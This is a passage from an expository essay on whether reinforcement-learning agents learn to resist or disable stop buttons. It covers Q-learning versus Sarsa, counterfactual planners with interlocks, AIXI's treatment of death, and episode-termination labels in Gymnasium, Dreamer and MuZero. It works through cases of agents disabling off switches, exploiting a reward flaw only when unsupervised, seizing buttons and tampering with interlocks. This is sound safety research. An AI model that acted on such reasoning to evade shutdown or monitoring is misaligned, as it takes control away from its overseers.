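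With the values for a world without interruptions, the best action in s₂ is worth 2 and the forced action is worth 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. Q-learning uses the 2 even after an interruption, so it still values the move to s₂ at 1 + ½ × 2 = 2. Sarsa uses the 1 after an interruption, which gives 1.5. If the operators interrupt half of the visits, Sarsa's average value for the move is 1.75. This is less than the 1.8 for staying in s₁, so Sarsa learns to stay there, where nobody interrupts it.

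*Safe-Sarsa* makes Sarsa safely interruptible by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the update, instead of the one that the interruption forced. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that a corrective reward has the same effect. The correction is αγ times the value of the action the agent would have taken minus the value of the forced one, where α is the learning rate. In the example this is α × ½ × (2 − 1), which makes up the difference between 1.5 and 2. For Q-learning the correction is always zero.

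These results seem to conflict with Riedl and Harrison's grid, where a Q-learning agent did learn to disable the button. The agents probably differ in how they record an interruption. In the calculation for that grid, the agent chose to stay in the blue cell, the remote control moved it out, and this lowered the value of staying. If the agent instead records the move as its own step out of the cell, the loss lowers the value of stepping out. Staying keeps its value of 1,000, so the agent has no reason to disable the button.

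The proofs also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. An operator who always intervenes in the same state would prevent this, so Orseau and Armstrong let the button fail at random. A press takes effect only with probability θ, which rises towards 1 as training continues. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − 1/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. About one press in seven then fails after 1,000 steps, and about one in fourteen after a million. The designers can choose a lower failure rate, but the proof doesn't cover a button that always works from the start, which is awkward for a safety device. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

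*Safely Interruptible Agents* extends its result on safe interruptibility to an idealised learner that, on average over time, comes to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The paper offers this learner as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. But the learner is uncomputable, and the modelled interruptions are temporary, so the learner survives each one and continues to learn.

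Q-learning makes an agent ignore its own interruptions, but when several agents learn side by side, the others' interruptions are part of its environment. For example, suppose robot A can take a corridor, which is worth 1 if robot B steps aside and 0 if it doesn't, or a detour worth 0.6. If an operator freezes B on half of A's trips, A learns that the corridor is worth 0.5 and takes the detour.

One remedy is pruning, in which all the agents delete a step from their training data whenever an operator interrupts any of them. A then learns only from trips on which B was free to move, and it uses the corridor. Pruning works only if every agent receives a signal about every interruption, and it can distort the data. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. Pruning single steps is less drastic but can have a similar effect. If operators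 interrupt robots mostly in the rain, and wheels slip more in the rain, the robots will underestimate how often their wheels slip.

### Which learning rules take interruptions into account

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study any situation in which the action carried out may differ from the one the agent's policy chose, for example because of a human override, a safety filter or a damaged motor. They add one element to the MDP, a rule that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the agent's policy and the current state.

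Langlois and Everitt show that an on-policy method can either ignore interruptions or take them into account, depending on which action it updates towards. Sarsa has two natural versions in their setting, both on-policy. *Virtual Sarsa*, which works like Safe-Sarsa, updates towards an action drawn from the agent's policy and ignores interruptions. *Empirical Sarsa* updates towards the action carried out and takes interruptions into account. Earlier experiments had suggested instead that off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, ignore interruptions, and that on-policy methods such as Sarsa do not.

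Whether a method accounts for modifications depends on the equation it solves in the long run. The equations for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa do not contain the modification rule. Langlois and Everitt prove that both methods converge to the best policy for a world without modifications, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and favour those with the highest total reward, do account for modifications, because an interruption that reduces the total counts against the policy.

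They tested one evolution strategy and the three other methods in three small environments. Two were the off-switch grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds* and a grid with a bottle of whisky. In the third, an agent chooses between doing a task for real and doing it in a simulation, and ends up in the other version 10 per cent of the time. It can complete the task honestly, for a reward of 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, or exploit a flaw in the reward, for 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation. Before the agent does the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, with a penalty of 3.

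The last column gives the average reward in this third environment, calculated from its rules:

| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Policy under the supervisor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, exploits in both | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, exploits in both | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation, exploits in both | 0.6 |
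| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Chooses the real task, exploits only there | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose the real task would earn 1.8. Q-learning earns much less, because its plan is best only if nobody stops it, and the supervisor always does. More training would not help, because Q-learning has already converged. Langlois and Everitt still consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the most preferable of the four, because their failure makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. The evolution strategy earns the most by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the supervisor stopping it in the real task and therefore avoids that task, but within each task it chooses its action as if nobody could override it.

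The whisky grid shows that disregarding a modification can also be a mistake. A bottle of whisky is on the agent's path to its goal. Drinking from it earns a small reward, but afterwards random actions replace most of the agent's own. Agents trained with either of the two methods that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky. Langlois and Everitt reply that designers can decide which modifications the agent disregards. If the record shows the action the agent chose rather than the one carried out, a Q-learning agent treats the random actions as part of its environment and learns to avoid the bottle. By the same reasoning, an agent that recorded interruptions this way would learn to disable the off switch.

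Designers may also want an agent to take account of a shutdown without resisting it. Operators might switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night and want it to leave its work in order first. A robot that disregards the shutdown will still start a job at 1:55. Orseau and Armstrong recognise this problem and say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

They are also unsure whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tried one such method, REINFORCE, in a single-decision problem. It behaved differently from the other four methods, and they leave its analysis to later work.

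### A planner with two models

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an agent that uses a learned world model to plan as if its stop button will not be pressed. The design uses two diagrams, one for what really happens and one for the imagined future the agent uses to compare plans.

In the first diagram, the *learning world*, the agent's action depends on the current state of the environment, and both influence the next state. The agent keeps a growing record of which state followed which action, and its policy depends on this record. To include a stop button, Holtman adds a mode, which is either "go" or "stop". In "go" mode, the agent does what its planner recommends. When somebody presses the button, the mode changes permanently to "stop" and the agent does nothing.

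The second diagram, the *planning world*, also has states and actions, but it adds a reward at each step and has no mode. It starts from the current state and uses L, a rule the agent has learned from its record, to predict later states. The agent works out which policy would earn the most discounted reward in this world, then takes that policy's first action in the real one. The planner may well predict that somebody will press the button, but in the planning world the press doesn't change what the agent can do, and the agent carries on working.

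L could be perfectly accurate, and the planner would still have no reason to prevent a press. L predicts how the environment responds to each action, and after a press the environment responds normally to an agent that does nothing. The rule that makes the agent stop is part of the agent rather than the environment, like the interruption policy in Orseau and Armstrong's design, so L doesn't need to include it.

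This depends on how the button works. If pressing it cut power to the robot's motors while the robot's computer kept issuing commands and recording the results, L would learn that commands have no effect after a press. The planner would then have a reason to prevent a press.

Shutdown could also return to the agent's planning through a detailed model of the agent's own computer. Holtman points out that L might learn to predict the robot's movements from the calculations in this modelled computer and ignore the actions that the planner wants to compare. Such a model could fit every past observation. He replies that L must also make good predictions about actions the agent has not yet taken. A preference for simpler models and a large record that includes some random exploration will usually produce an L that does this.

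Holtman claims only that the agent has "no direct incentive" to prevent people from pressing the button. He argues this from the structure of the diagrams and doesn't prove a theorem about the agent's behaviour. He supports the argument with a general property of indifference. An agent is indifferent to a part of the planning world if no change to its value would alter the expected total reward. This holds for anything that the agent's actions influence but that isn't on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. The mode isn't in the planning world, so it can't be on such a path. But the physical button is part of the environment, which does affect reward. The agent is therefore indifferent to what a press would do to it, but it might still have other uses for the button, such as using its metal.

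The same paper contains another case in which ignorance and indifference produce the same behaviour. People can update this agent's reward function through an input terminal, but in its planning world the current reward function never changes. The agent behaves exactly like an agent Holtman built earlier by adding a balancing term to the reward. He prefers the later design because its safety properties can be seen in the diagram, whereas those of the earlier design needed dense proofs.

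A simpler way to plan with the wrong model is to look only N steps ahead. Holtman suggests this as a safety feature in its own right, since such an agent makes no long-term plans. But limiting how far the agent looks ahead does little to protect a stop button. In the button problem without discounting, an agent that looks 14 steps ahead expects to earn 13.1 by leaving the button alone and 13 by disabling it. At 15 steps, disabling the button is slightly better. An agent that plans as if the button will not be pressed leaves it alone whether it looks 15 steps ahead or 15,000.

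Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world, which maximises reward, from the real agent, which only carries out the resulting plan. The button does not reduce reward in the planning world. In Holtman's view, the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would remove the button to get more reward therefore confuses the two worlds. If we insist on giving the real agent a reward function too, it can be one that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent follows its policy. This answer is right for an agent that has this structure. But any behaviour maximises some reward function of that kind, so the answer gives no reason to expect that a system built in another way would develop the same structure.

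### What the planner may still do to the button

The power-seeking theorems still apply to the planning world, so the agent may come into conflict with people who want to stop it. In Holtman's example, an agent seizes the button as a first step towards threatening people. He recommends that overseers watch for this so that they can press the button first. If the agent expects them to succeed every time, it loses its incentive to try to seize the button.

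Holtman also adds an interlock that stops the agent if the expected reward of its best plan exceeds a fixed limit. If ordinary work is worth 100 and the limit is 120, the interlock will stop an agent whose best plan is a takeover worth 150 before it takes the first step. A takeover plan worth 110 will not trigger the interlock, and Holtman accepts that the agent has then become unsafe. A third interlock stops the agent after a fixed time, in case nobody is left who can press the button.

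The agent may also destroy the button by accident. In Holtman's example, an agent that makes paperclips dismantles its input terminal for spare parts or scrap metal. He suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a steady supply of parts and metal closer by, so that the agent always has a source that is easier to use. This helps only if L correctly predicts that the other source is easier. L might also fail to predict that some useful action will damage the button, or the agent might damage it while exploring at random. Holtman says designers can reduce these risks but cannot prove they are zero, and he recommends several independent safety mechanisms.

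He proposes protecting the agent's computer, which may contain the interlocks, with a safety zone that has sensors and a penalty for entering it. Let B be the most that any plan to tamper with the computer could gain. If the penalty is 200B, even a plan with a 99 per cent chance of avoiding detection has an expected penalty of 2B, twice the most it could gain. But with a very high penalty, the agent may build defences around the zone to stop anything from setting off the sensors, and these defences could endanger bystanders.

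Alternatively, Holtman suggests a trap that exploits the agent's disregard for its interlocks. A separate zone contains a button that gives the agent a reward greater than B when pressed, and entering this zone carries a lower penalty than entering the others. An agent with limited resources that finds an easy way past the sensors will go for this button first. Pressing it triggers an interlock that stops the agent. The interlock doesn't exist in the planning world, so the agent has no reason to disable it beforehand.

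As in the button problem, none of this gives the agent a reason to repair a broken stop button. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge this limitation and hope that later research will move from indifference to agents that actively help people correct them.

For the same reason, any helper that Holtman's planner builds is unlikely to have interlocks. The interlock on expected reward partly addresses this, because it measures what the agent and its helpers could achieve together. If that total passes the limit while the agent is still building the helper, the interlock stops the agent before it finishes. But if the total passes the limit only after the helper has started, the interlock stops the original agent and the helper keeps running. Holtman describes stopping every such helper in an emergency as an unsolved problem.

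## AIXI, a learner that cannot observe its own death

If operators stop an agent and later restart it, the agent can learn how stopping affects its reward, but after a permanent shutdown it records nothing to learn from. The most detailed theory of how this limit affects a learner concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000.

In each cycle, AIXI chooses an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know its environment, so it considers, roughly speaking, every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each one starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. After each percept, AIXI shifts weight towards the environments that predicted that percept best. It then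 takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over all the environments. No computer could carry out this calculation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under these weights, although other agents can earn more in some environments.

AIXI's model predicts percepts from the agent's past actions and percepts. It has no list of states, so the designer doesn't have to decide whether to include one for shutdown.

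### Missing probability

The probabilities of everything that could happen next normally add up to 1. AIXI's can add up to less, because some of the programs it considers stop producing percepts, for instance by entering an endless loop. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so AIXI cannot exclude them. A rule whose probabilities may fall short of 1 in this way is a *semimeasure*. If ν is such a rule, its shortfall after history h and action a is

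L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over all possible percepts e.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this shortfall as the probability that the agent dies at that step. In this theory, an agent is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

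Their Theorem 5 relates this kind of death to the shutdown states of earlier sections. Any semimeasure can be extended with a "death percept" that has reward 0, receives all the missing probability, and repeats forever once it occurs. The probabilities then add up to 1, and every policy keeps its value because the death percepts add no reward.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of this effect on a choice between two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a ½ chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by ½, the second by ¼, and so on. Always taking action 1 has a value of ½ + ¼ + … = 1, and always taking action 2 has a value of 2 × (½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + …) = ⅔. The agent therefore chooses action 1, although nothing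 in its model represents death. It would choose action 2 only if that action's reward were more than 3.

An agent can thus have an incentive to avoid shutdown without any shutdown state in its model. In the small decision problem, deleting ∅ removed the incentive because the probabilities in an MDP must add up to 1, so "off" had to lead somewhere else. The probabilities in a semimeasure can add up to less than 1, and the missing probability lowers the agent's expected reward. Solomonoff normalisation, a common adjustment, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. After this adjustment, always taking action 2 is worth 2, and the agent takes it every time, much like the agent that planned as if nobody would press its button.

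### Where zero lies

The power-seeking theorems rely on swapping the reward for shutdown with the rewards for other states. This is impossible for AIXI, because death always has a reward of 0. Whether AIXI avoids death depends on how the other rewards compare with 0.

Suppose that "off" in the small decision problem ends the stream of percepts, and that the rewards of A, B and C are independent uniform draws. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, "on" is better in every draw, and if they lie between −1 and 0, "off" is. If they lie between −1 and 1, "off" is better when all three are negative, which happens in 1/8 of draws. When ∅ was an ordinary state with its own random reward, "off" was better in 1/4 of draws, whatever the range.

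Martin and colleagues prove two results of this kind for an agent that already knows its environment. They assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death, because that action is worth 0 and some other action is worth more (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8). Neither theorem covers an action that is very likely, but not certain, to be fatal.

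Subtracting the same amount from every reward can therefore change whether an agent avoids death, although such a change normally makes no difference to which policy is best. In the button problem with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, leaving the button alone was worth 50.25 and disabling it was worth 99. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes a working step worth −1 and the step spent disabling the button worth −2. If being switched off also gives −2 per step, leaving the button alone is worth −149.75 and disabling it is worth −101, so the agent still disables it. If being switched off ends the percepts, the values are −50.25 and −101, so the agent leaves the button alone. In that case, it would do even better by pressing the button itself, which is worth −2.

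Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, because an agent that received them would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find a way, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. The designers would not have to specify a forbidden condition, which a clever agent might get around. They call the proposal tentative and concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. Such an agent would also fail one of Carey's requirements for an agent that accepts correction, since it has a strong incentive to get its shutdown button pressed.

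### Twenty steps without dying

AIXI doesn't know its environment and has to estimate the risk of death from experience. Martin and colleagues normalise any risky environment to define a safe counterpart, which differs only in that the agent can't die in it. They prove in Theorem 10 that AIXI's belief in the risky environment never rises relative to its belief in the safe one. The ratio of the first belief to the second is multiplied by 1 − q each time the agent survives a step on which the risk of death was q. Only the agent's death could raise the ratio, and the agent can't update its beliefs after it dies.

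For example, suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at every step. Under the other, it has none. They agree about everything else. After 20 steps the ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the agent gives the risky hypothesis a probability of 0.12/1.12, or about 11 per cent. Multiplying this by 10 per cent gives its estimate of the risk at the next step:

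| Steps survived | Belief in the risky hypothesis | Estimated risk at the next step | Share of agents still alive if the risk is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 35% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 12% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0.15% | 1.5% |

The agent has reasoned correctly. Suppose there are 2,000 of these agents, half in each environment. After 20 steps, all 1,000 in the safe environment are still running, but only about 122 in the risky one are. About 11 per cent of the survivors are therefore in the risky environment, the same probability each survivor assigns to being there. But the 122 underestimate their own risk by a factor of nine. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, because AIXI experiences only the histories in which it stays alive.

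Theorem 11 extends the result to AIXI's full set of hypotheses. If the true environment is computable and risky, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along the path it actually follows, however large the real risk is. The proof shows that the expected squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe counterpart, summed over all time, are at most ln 2 · K, where K is now the complexity of the safe counterpart. Because this sum is finite, the differences must tend to zero.

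An agent that faces a constant 10 per cent risk is certain to die eventually, so no actual agent reaches the limit. The table better shows what happens within a lifetime. The result also depends on which hypotheses the agent considers. If it considered only a 10 per cent risk and a 5 per cent risk, its estimate would fall to 5 per cent and stay there. Martin and colleagues note that Theorem 11 relies on AIXI's particular starting weights, though Theorem 10 does not.

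The grid-world agent could have learned from interruptions that it should disable its button, because each one left it running and worse off. AIXI learns the opposite from a risk of permanent shutdown, and the more risk it survives, the safer it believes it is. (Many practical learners avoid the difficulty because they receive a signal when an episode ends and then start another.)

However, a false sense of safety doesn't necessarily stop an agent from disabling the button. Suppose the agent in the button problem has the two hypotheses above, that p is 0.1 or 0, and must choose once and for all. With γ = 0.99, leaving the button alone is worth about 9.2 if p is 0.1 and 100 if p is 0, while disabling it is worth 99 in both cases. The agent therefore disables the button if it thinks the probability that p is 0.1 is above about 1.1 per cent. If it started at 50 per cent, it would have to survive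 43 steps before it preferred to leave the button alone, and if p really were 0.1, only about one agent in a hundred would survive that long. An agent that can disable the button at the start does so immediately, so it never gets the evidence that would lower its estimate of the risk. The bias should therefore matter most for agents that faced the risk for a long time because they couldn't avoid it.

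It could also weaken the proposed tripwire. If an agent with negative rewards tries to destroy itself and survives, it learns that this method probably doesn't work. After surviving many attempts, it might stop trying even though another method would still work.

### The cliff the agent never tries

In Martin and colleagues' last example, an agent can either stay where it is, which is always safe, or jump off a cliff, which is always fatal. AIXI never jumps. Because staying is safe in both the true environment and its safe counterpart, surviving gives AIXI no evidence about which one it is in. Martin and colleagues describe AIXI as learning that it will live forever but not that it is immortal, since it still believes that a jump might kill it.

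This is part of a broader limitation. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

Whether the agent keeps avoiding the jump depends on how much reward it expects if it survives. Suppose that staying gives a reward of 1 per step, and that the agent thinks the jump has an even chance of being fatal and otherwise leads to a place that gives 1.5 per step. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100 and jumping is worth half of 150, or 75. The agent therefore stays, and after a million steps it still thinks the jump has an even chance of killing it. If it expected 3 per step after surviving, jumping would be worth 150 and it would jump at once.

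An agent can therefore underestimate the risk of one route to shutdown while still avoiding another. If operators have switched off robots at random for years, a robot that is still running will have come to assign a low probability to being switched off this way. It may still avoid a master switch that nobody has ever touched, because its initial estimate of what that switch does has not changed. For AIXI, that initial estimate depends on which programs are short, which in turn depends on the reference computer that runs them. *Bad Universal Priors* shows that without further assumptions about this computer, AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed even in some simple classes of problem.

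### Can AIXI represent its own destruction?

Two years before Martin and colleagues' paper, Bensinger (2014) argued in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI could not conclude that it would die. In his account, AIXI treats the world as a machine for producing its experiences, so it always expects more of them. If AIXI dropped an anvil on the computer running it, it might expect to keep seeing the laboratory, or to see it more clearly because the dirty camera lens was gone.

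Bensinger's essay is a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI, who proposes teaching it to avoid danger by lowering its reward as it approaches a cliff. Bensinger gives three reasons this might fail. AIXI would learn which dangers its programmers notice, and they might miss the most unusual ones. It might suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and small punishments would not stop it from finding out. It might also learn that the punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, and try the cliff when nobody is there.

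A reply in the discussion of *responses to all criticisms of aixi* calls Bensinger's treatment of death "somewhat incorrect" because it overlooks programs that produce a finite number of percepts and then keep running without producing more. AIXI's hypotheses include such programs, and it may sometimes assign them high probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adopts the same interpretation. When the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to less than one, it treats the shortfall as the probability that the sequence ends at that point.

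Bensinger had partly anticipated this, writing in the comments that a program that halts predicts how everything could come to an end, not how the world would look without AIXI in it. The distinction makes no difference to AIXI, which maximizes only the rewards it receives, though it would matter to an agent with goals for what happened after its death. The reply seems right that AIXI can represent its own death, but this doesn't ensure that AIXI gives death a realistic probability. By Theorem 11, experience on the path AIXI follows makes its estimate too low, so it may still end up as reckless as Bensinger feared, though for a different reason.

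He also argued that AIXI cannot learn from the deaths of others, because it doesn't regard itself as one of them. One commenter made a similar point about two copies of AIXI, arguing that destroying one wouldn't end the other's percepts, so the survivor would treat the destruction as one more observation. Another commenter replied that if several computable versions of AIXI were in one room and could inspect each other's data, one might learn to avoid anvils after seeing what an anvil did to another.

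AIXI can learn about danger to itself from seeing another machine destroyed, even though it treats this as just another observation. Suppose it assigns a probability of 80 per cent to anvils being harmless, 15 per cent to their destroying every robot including its own, and 5 per cent to their destroying every robot except its own. When it sees an anvil crush another robot, it rules out the first hypothesis. The other two rise to 75 and 25 per cent, so its estimate of the probability that an anvil would destroy its own robot rises from 15 to 75 per cent. This is consistent with Theorem 10, because the ratio between the last two hypotheses is still 3 to 1. But no number of crushed robots will change that ratio, so AIXI's starting probabilities determine how much it can learn from seeing other robots destroyed.

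AIXI has more trouble representing changes to its own reasoning. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to alter their mind. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. It can therefore plan for operators who switch it off, but not for operators who rewrite the rule it uses to choose actions. *responses to all criticisms of aixi* argues that this is less serious than it looks, since AIXI can learn that outside tampering affects whether its actuators carry out the actions it chose.

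Researchers have also built variants of AIXI that model themselves. Reflective AIXI has hypotheses as powerful as the agent itself, and Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent approach, though it still assumes unlimited computation.

### Death or ignorance

All of Martin and colleagues' results depend on interpreting the missing probability as death. Hutter, one of the three, has since questioned this in *Value Under Ignorance*, where he and Wyeth write that they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. It arises because some programs stop making predictions, which may be a defect of the programs rather than a danger to the agent. Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next.

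An agent then needs a rule for valuing what it cannot predict. The rule they examine assumes the worst: the missing probability goes to whichever continuation would give the least reward. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a run of zeros, and the agent behaves exactly as if it expected to die. In their example with two actions, however, the lowest possible reward is 1. Always taking action 2 then gives 2 at each step for as long as the predictions last and at least 1 at every step afterwards, which is worth 4/3. The interpretation now decides what the agent does:

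| Missing probability treated as | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Nothing, after normalisation | 1 | 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and say that ignorance alone doesn't justify this pessimism. Theorem 8 would no longer apply to an agent that did follow the rule. With rewards between −1 and 0, the worst continuation is a reward of −1 at every step, so the agent would never prefer that its percepts end, and the tripwire would have no effect.

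## Reinforcement-learning agents that learn their own world model

AIXI has to infer its own end from missing probability, but practical reinforcement-learning systems usually record it. The training program divides the agent's experience into episodes, records how each one ended and restarts the agent. An agent that learns a world model from these records might learn about shutdown even if its designers never specified it. Whether it does depends partly on how the program labels the endings.

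### Terminated or truncated

Gymnasium, a widely used software interface between learning agents and their training environments, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. After each action, the environment returns an observation, a reward, diagnostic information and two yes-or-no signals, "terminated" and "truncated". According to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of Gymnasium's documentation, an episode terminates when the agent reaches a terminal state defined by the environment, for example because a robot has fallen over or finished its task. An episode is truncated when something outside the decision problem cuts it short, usually a time limit. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that a time limit stops an agent from wandering in circles forever.

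The labels matter because of how agents learn. Like the Q-learning agent in Riedl and Harrison's grid, many agents adjust their value estimates after each step. For the value V(s) of the current state s, the target is

y = r + γ(1 − terminated) · V(s′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and "terminated" is 1 or 0. Using the estimate V(s′) in place of rewards that haven't arrived yet is known as bootstrapping. After a termination the second term vanishes and the target is just r. After a truncation the second term stays, so the agent learns values as if the episode had continued. Older versions of OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, gave a single "done" signal for both kinds of ending. The Farama Foundation's *Initializing Environments* marks the equation with "done" in place of "terminated" as wrong, because it also discards the future after a time limit.

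Neither definition mentions a person pressing a stop button, so the designer has to choose how to label a press. In the button problem with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this choice decides whether the agent resists. Suppose the agent learns from records that contain many presses. If the program labels each press as a termination, the target is 1 after a press and 1 + 0.99V otherwise. V then settles at the correct value of 50.25, and the agent learns to disable the button because doing so is worth 99. If the program labels each press as a truncation, the target is always 1 + 0.99V. V then settles at 100, as if p were zero, and the agent leaves the button alone.

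Truncation thus has the same effect as Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward, since the agent receives its own estimate of the reward it would have received by continuing. It also has the same weakness, because this compensation has to be accurate. With truncation, the compensation depends on V(s′), the estimated value of the agent's last observation. If that observation looks like ordinary work, further experience keeps the estimate accurate. But if it is a dark camera image, no episode continues from it, so nothing corrects the estimate. A lookup table would leave the value at its starting point, which is often zero, and if it is zero, truncation has the same effect as termination. A neural network would extrapolate from similar images. A designer who wants the agent to disregard shutdown should therefore bootstrap from the observation just before the button press.

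Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the two ways of handling an ending, using time limits instead of stop buttons. In one small grid, an agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching one goal, 20 for reaching another, and −1 for each move. Every episode stops after three steps. If the time limit counts as a termination, an agent that can't observe the time learns values as if episodes ended at random. It values a cell three moves from the larger reward at about 20 and always heads for the nearest goal. If the time limit counts as a truncation, it values the same cell at about 46 and heads for the larger reward whether or not the episode leaves enough time to get there.

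Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of only 200 steps and bootstrapped at the time limit. The trained robot hopped for at least a million steps, 5,000 times as long as any training episode. When they instead gave a robot a clock and treated the time limit as a real ending, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance. That is the best policy if rewards stop at the limit, but few people would want a factory robot to do this when it is about to be switched off.

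Pardo and colleagues write that bootstrapping is valid for "any early termination causes" that don't belong to the environment, which could include an operator's decision to stop the robot. But none of their agents could influence the time limit. The experiments show that truncation makes an agent plan past an ending, but only the arithmetic above supports the conclusion that the agent would leave a stop button alone.

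An agent without a clock may also learn to associate endings with particular places. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the agent spends a whole episode of T steps in one state, that state seems to end the episode with probability 1/T. If the agent always leaves the state at once, the state seems safe. If operators always switch robots off at the charging station and the program labels this as a termination, the robots could learn to avoid the station without representing the operators.

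### Dreamer's prediction that the episode will continue

A model-based agent predicts what will happen next and can use its predictions to practise, while an agent that only learns values doesn't need to make such predictions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples. Its world model compresses each observation into a code and predicts how the code will change after each action. One neural network, the actor, chooses actions in these predicted futures, and another, the critic, estimates the value of the results.

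The model has a separate part for endings. From the current code it predicts a continuation flag c, which is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it stops. The flag enters the return that the critic learns to predict:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here v is the critic's estimate, and λ sets how much weight goes to later rewards in the imagined future. When c is 0, only the current reward remains. Dreamer can therefore model shutdown without a designer adding a shutdown state, if its recorded experience includes shutdowns with the flag at 0 and its observations contain clues about when they happen.

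Hafner and colleagues use γ = 0.997, which makes the agent more patient than the one in the button problem. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step, and shutdowns with probability 0.01 per step appear in the data with c = 0. Under an accurate model, leaving the button alone is worth about 77 and disabling it is worth about 332. If the program stores the same shutdowns with c = 1, leaving the button alone is worth about 333, which is 1 more than disabling it, so the agent would leave it alone.

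If nobody presses the button during training, the continuation predictor is trained only on flags of 1. It uses logistic regression, whose output can come very close to 1 but never reach it, so the model always predicts some chance that the episode will end. At γ = 0.997, a predicted risk of only about nine in a million per step is enough to make disabling the button worthwhile. Training does little to push the predicted risk that low, because predicting a 1-in-10,000 chance of an ending that never comes adds only about 0.0001 per step to the training loss.

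But this leftover risk doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to disable the button. If the model predicts the same risk whether or not the button works, the agent only discounts future rewards slightly more. It would have a reason to disable the button only if the model predicted fewer endings afterwards, and data without any presses contain no evidence for this. Any difference the model predicted would be an accident of how the network generalises, and could also make a working button look safer than a broken one.

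Once Dreamer's training data include shutdown, its world model always gives shutdown a nonzero probability. To keep training stable, Hafner and colleagues mix 1 per cent of uniform randomness into the distributions from which the model draws its codes. Every code can therefore be drawn, including any that has come to represent being off.

Unlike some learned models, Dreamer's is also trained to reconstruct its observations. If a lamp on the robot lights up when somebody presses the button, this training encourages the model to represent the lamp even if it makes no difference to reward.

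### Models that keep only what affects value

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which learned to play these games without knowing their rules. MuZero turns its observations into a hidden state and updates this state for each move it considers. From each hidden state, it predicts the next reward, the value of the position and its own choice of move. Training compares these predictions, up to five steps ahead, with what the game and MuZero's search later produced. The hidden state doesn't have to match the real state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

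MuZero has no continuation flag. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, was given the rules and stopped searching when it reached the end of a game. MuZero's search can continue past the end because training treats a finished game as a state that no move can leave and whose value stays the same. If training treated shutdown as the end of a game, MuZero would learn something very like ∅, the terminal state in Turner and colleagues' theorems.

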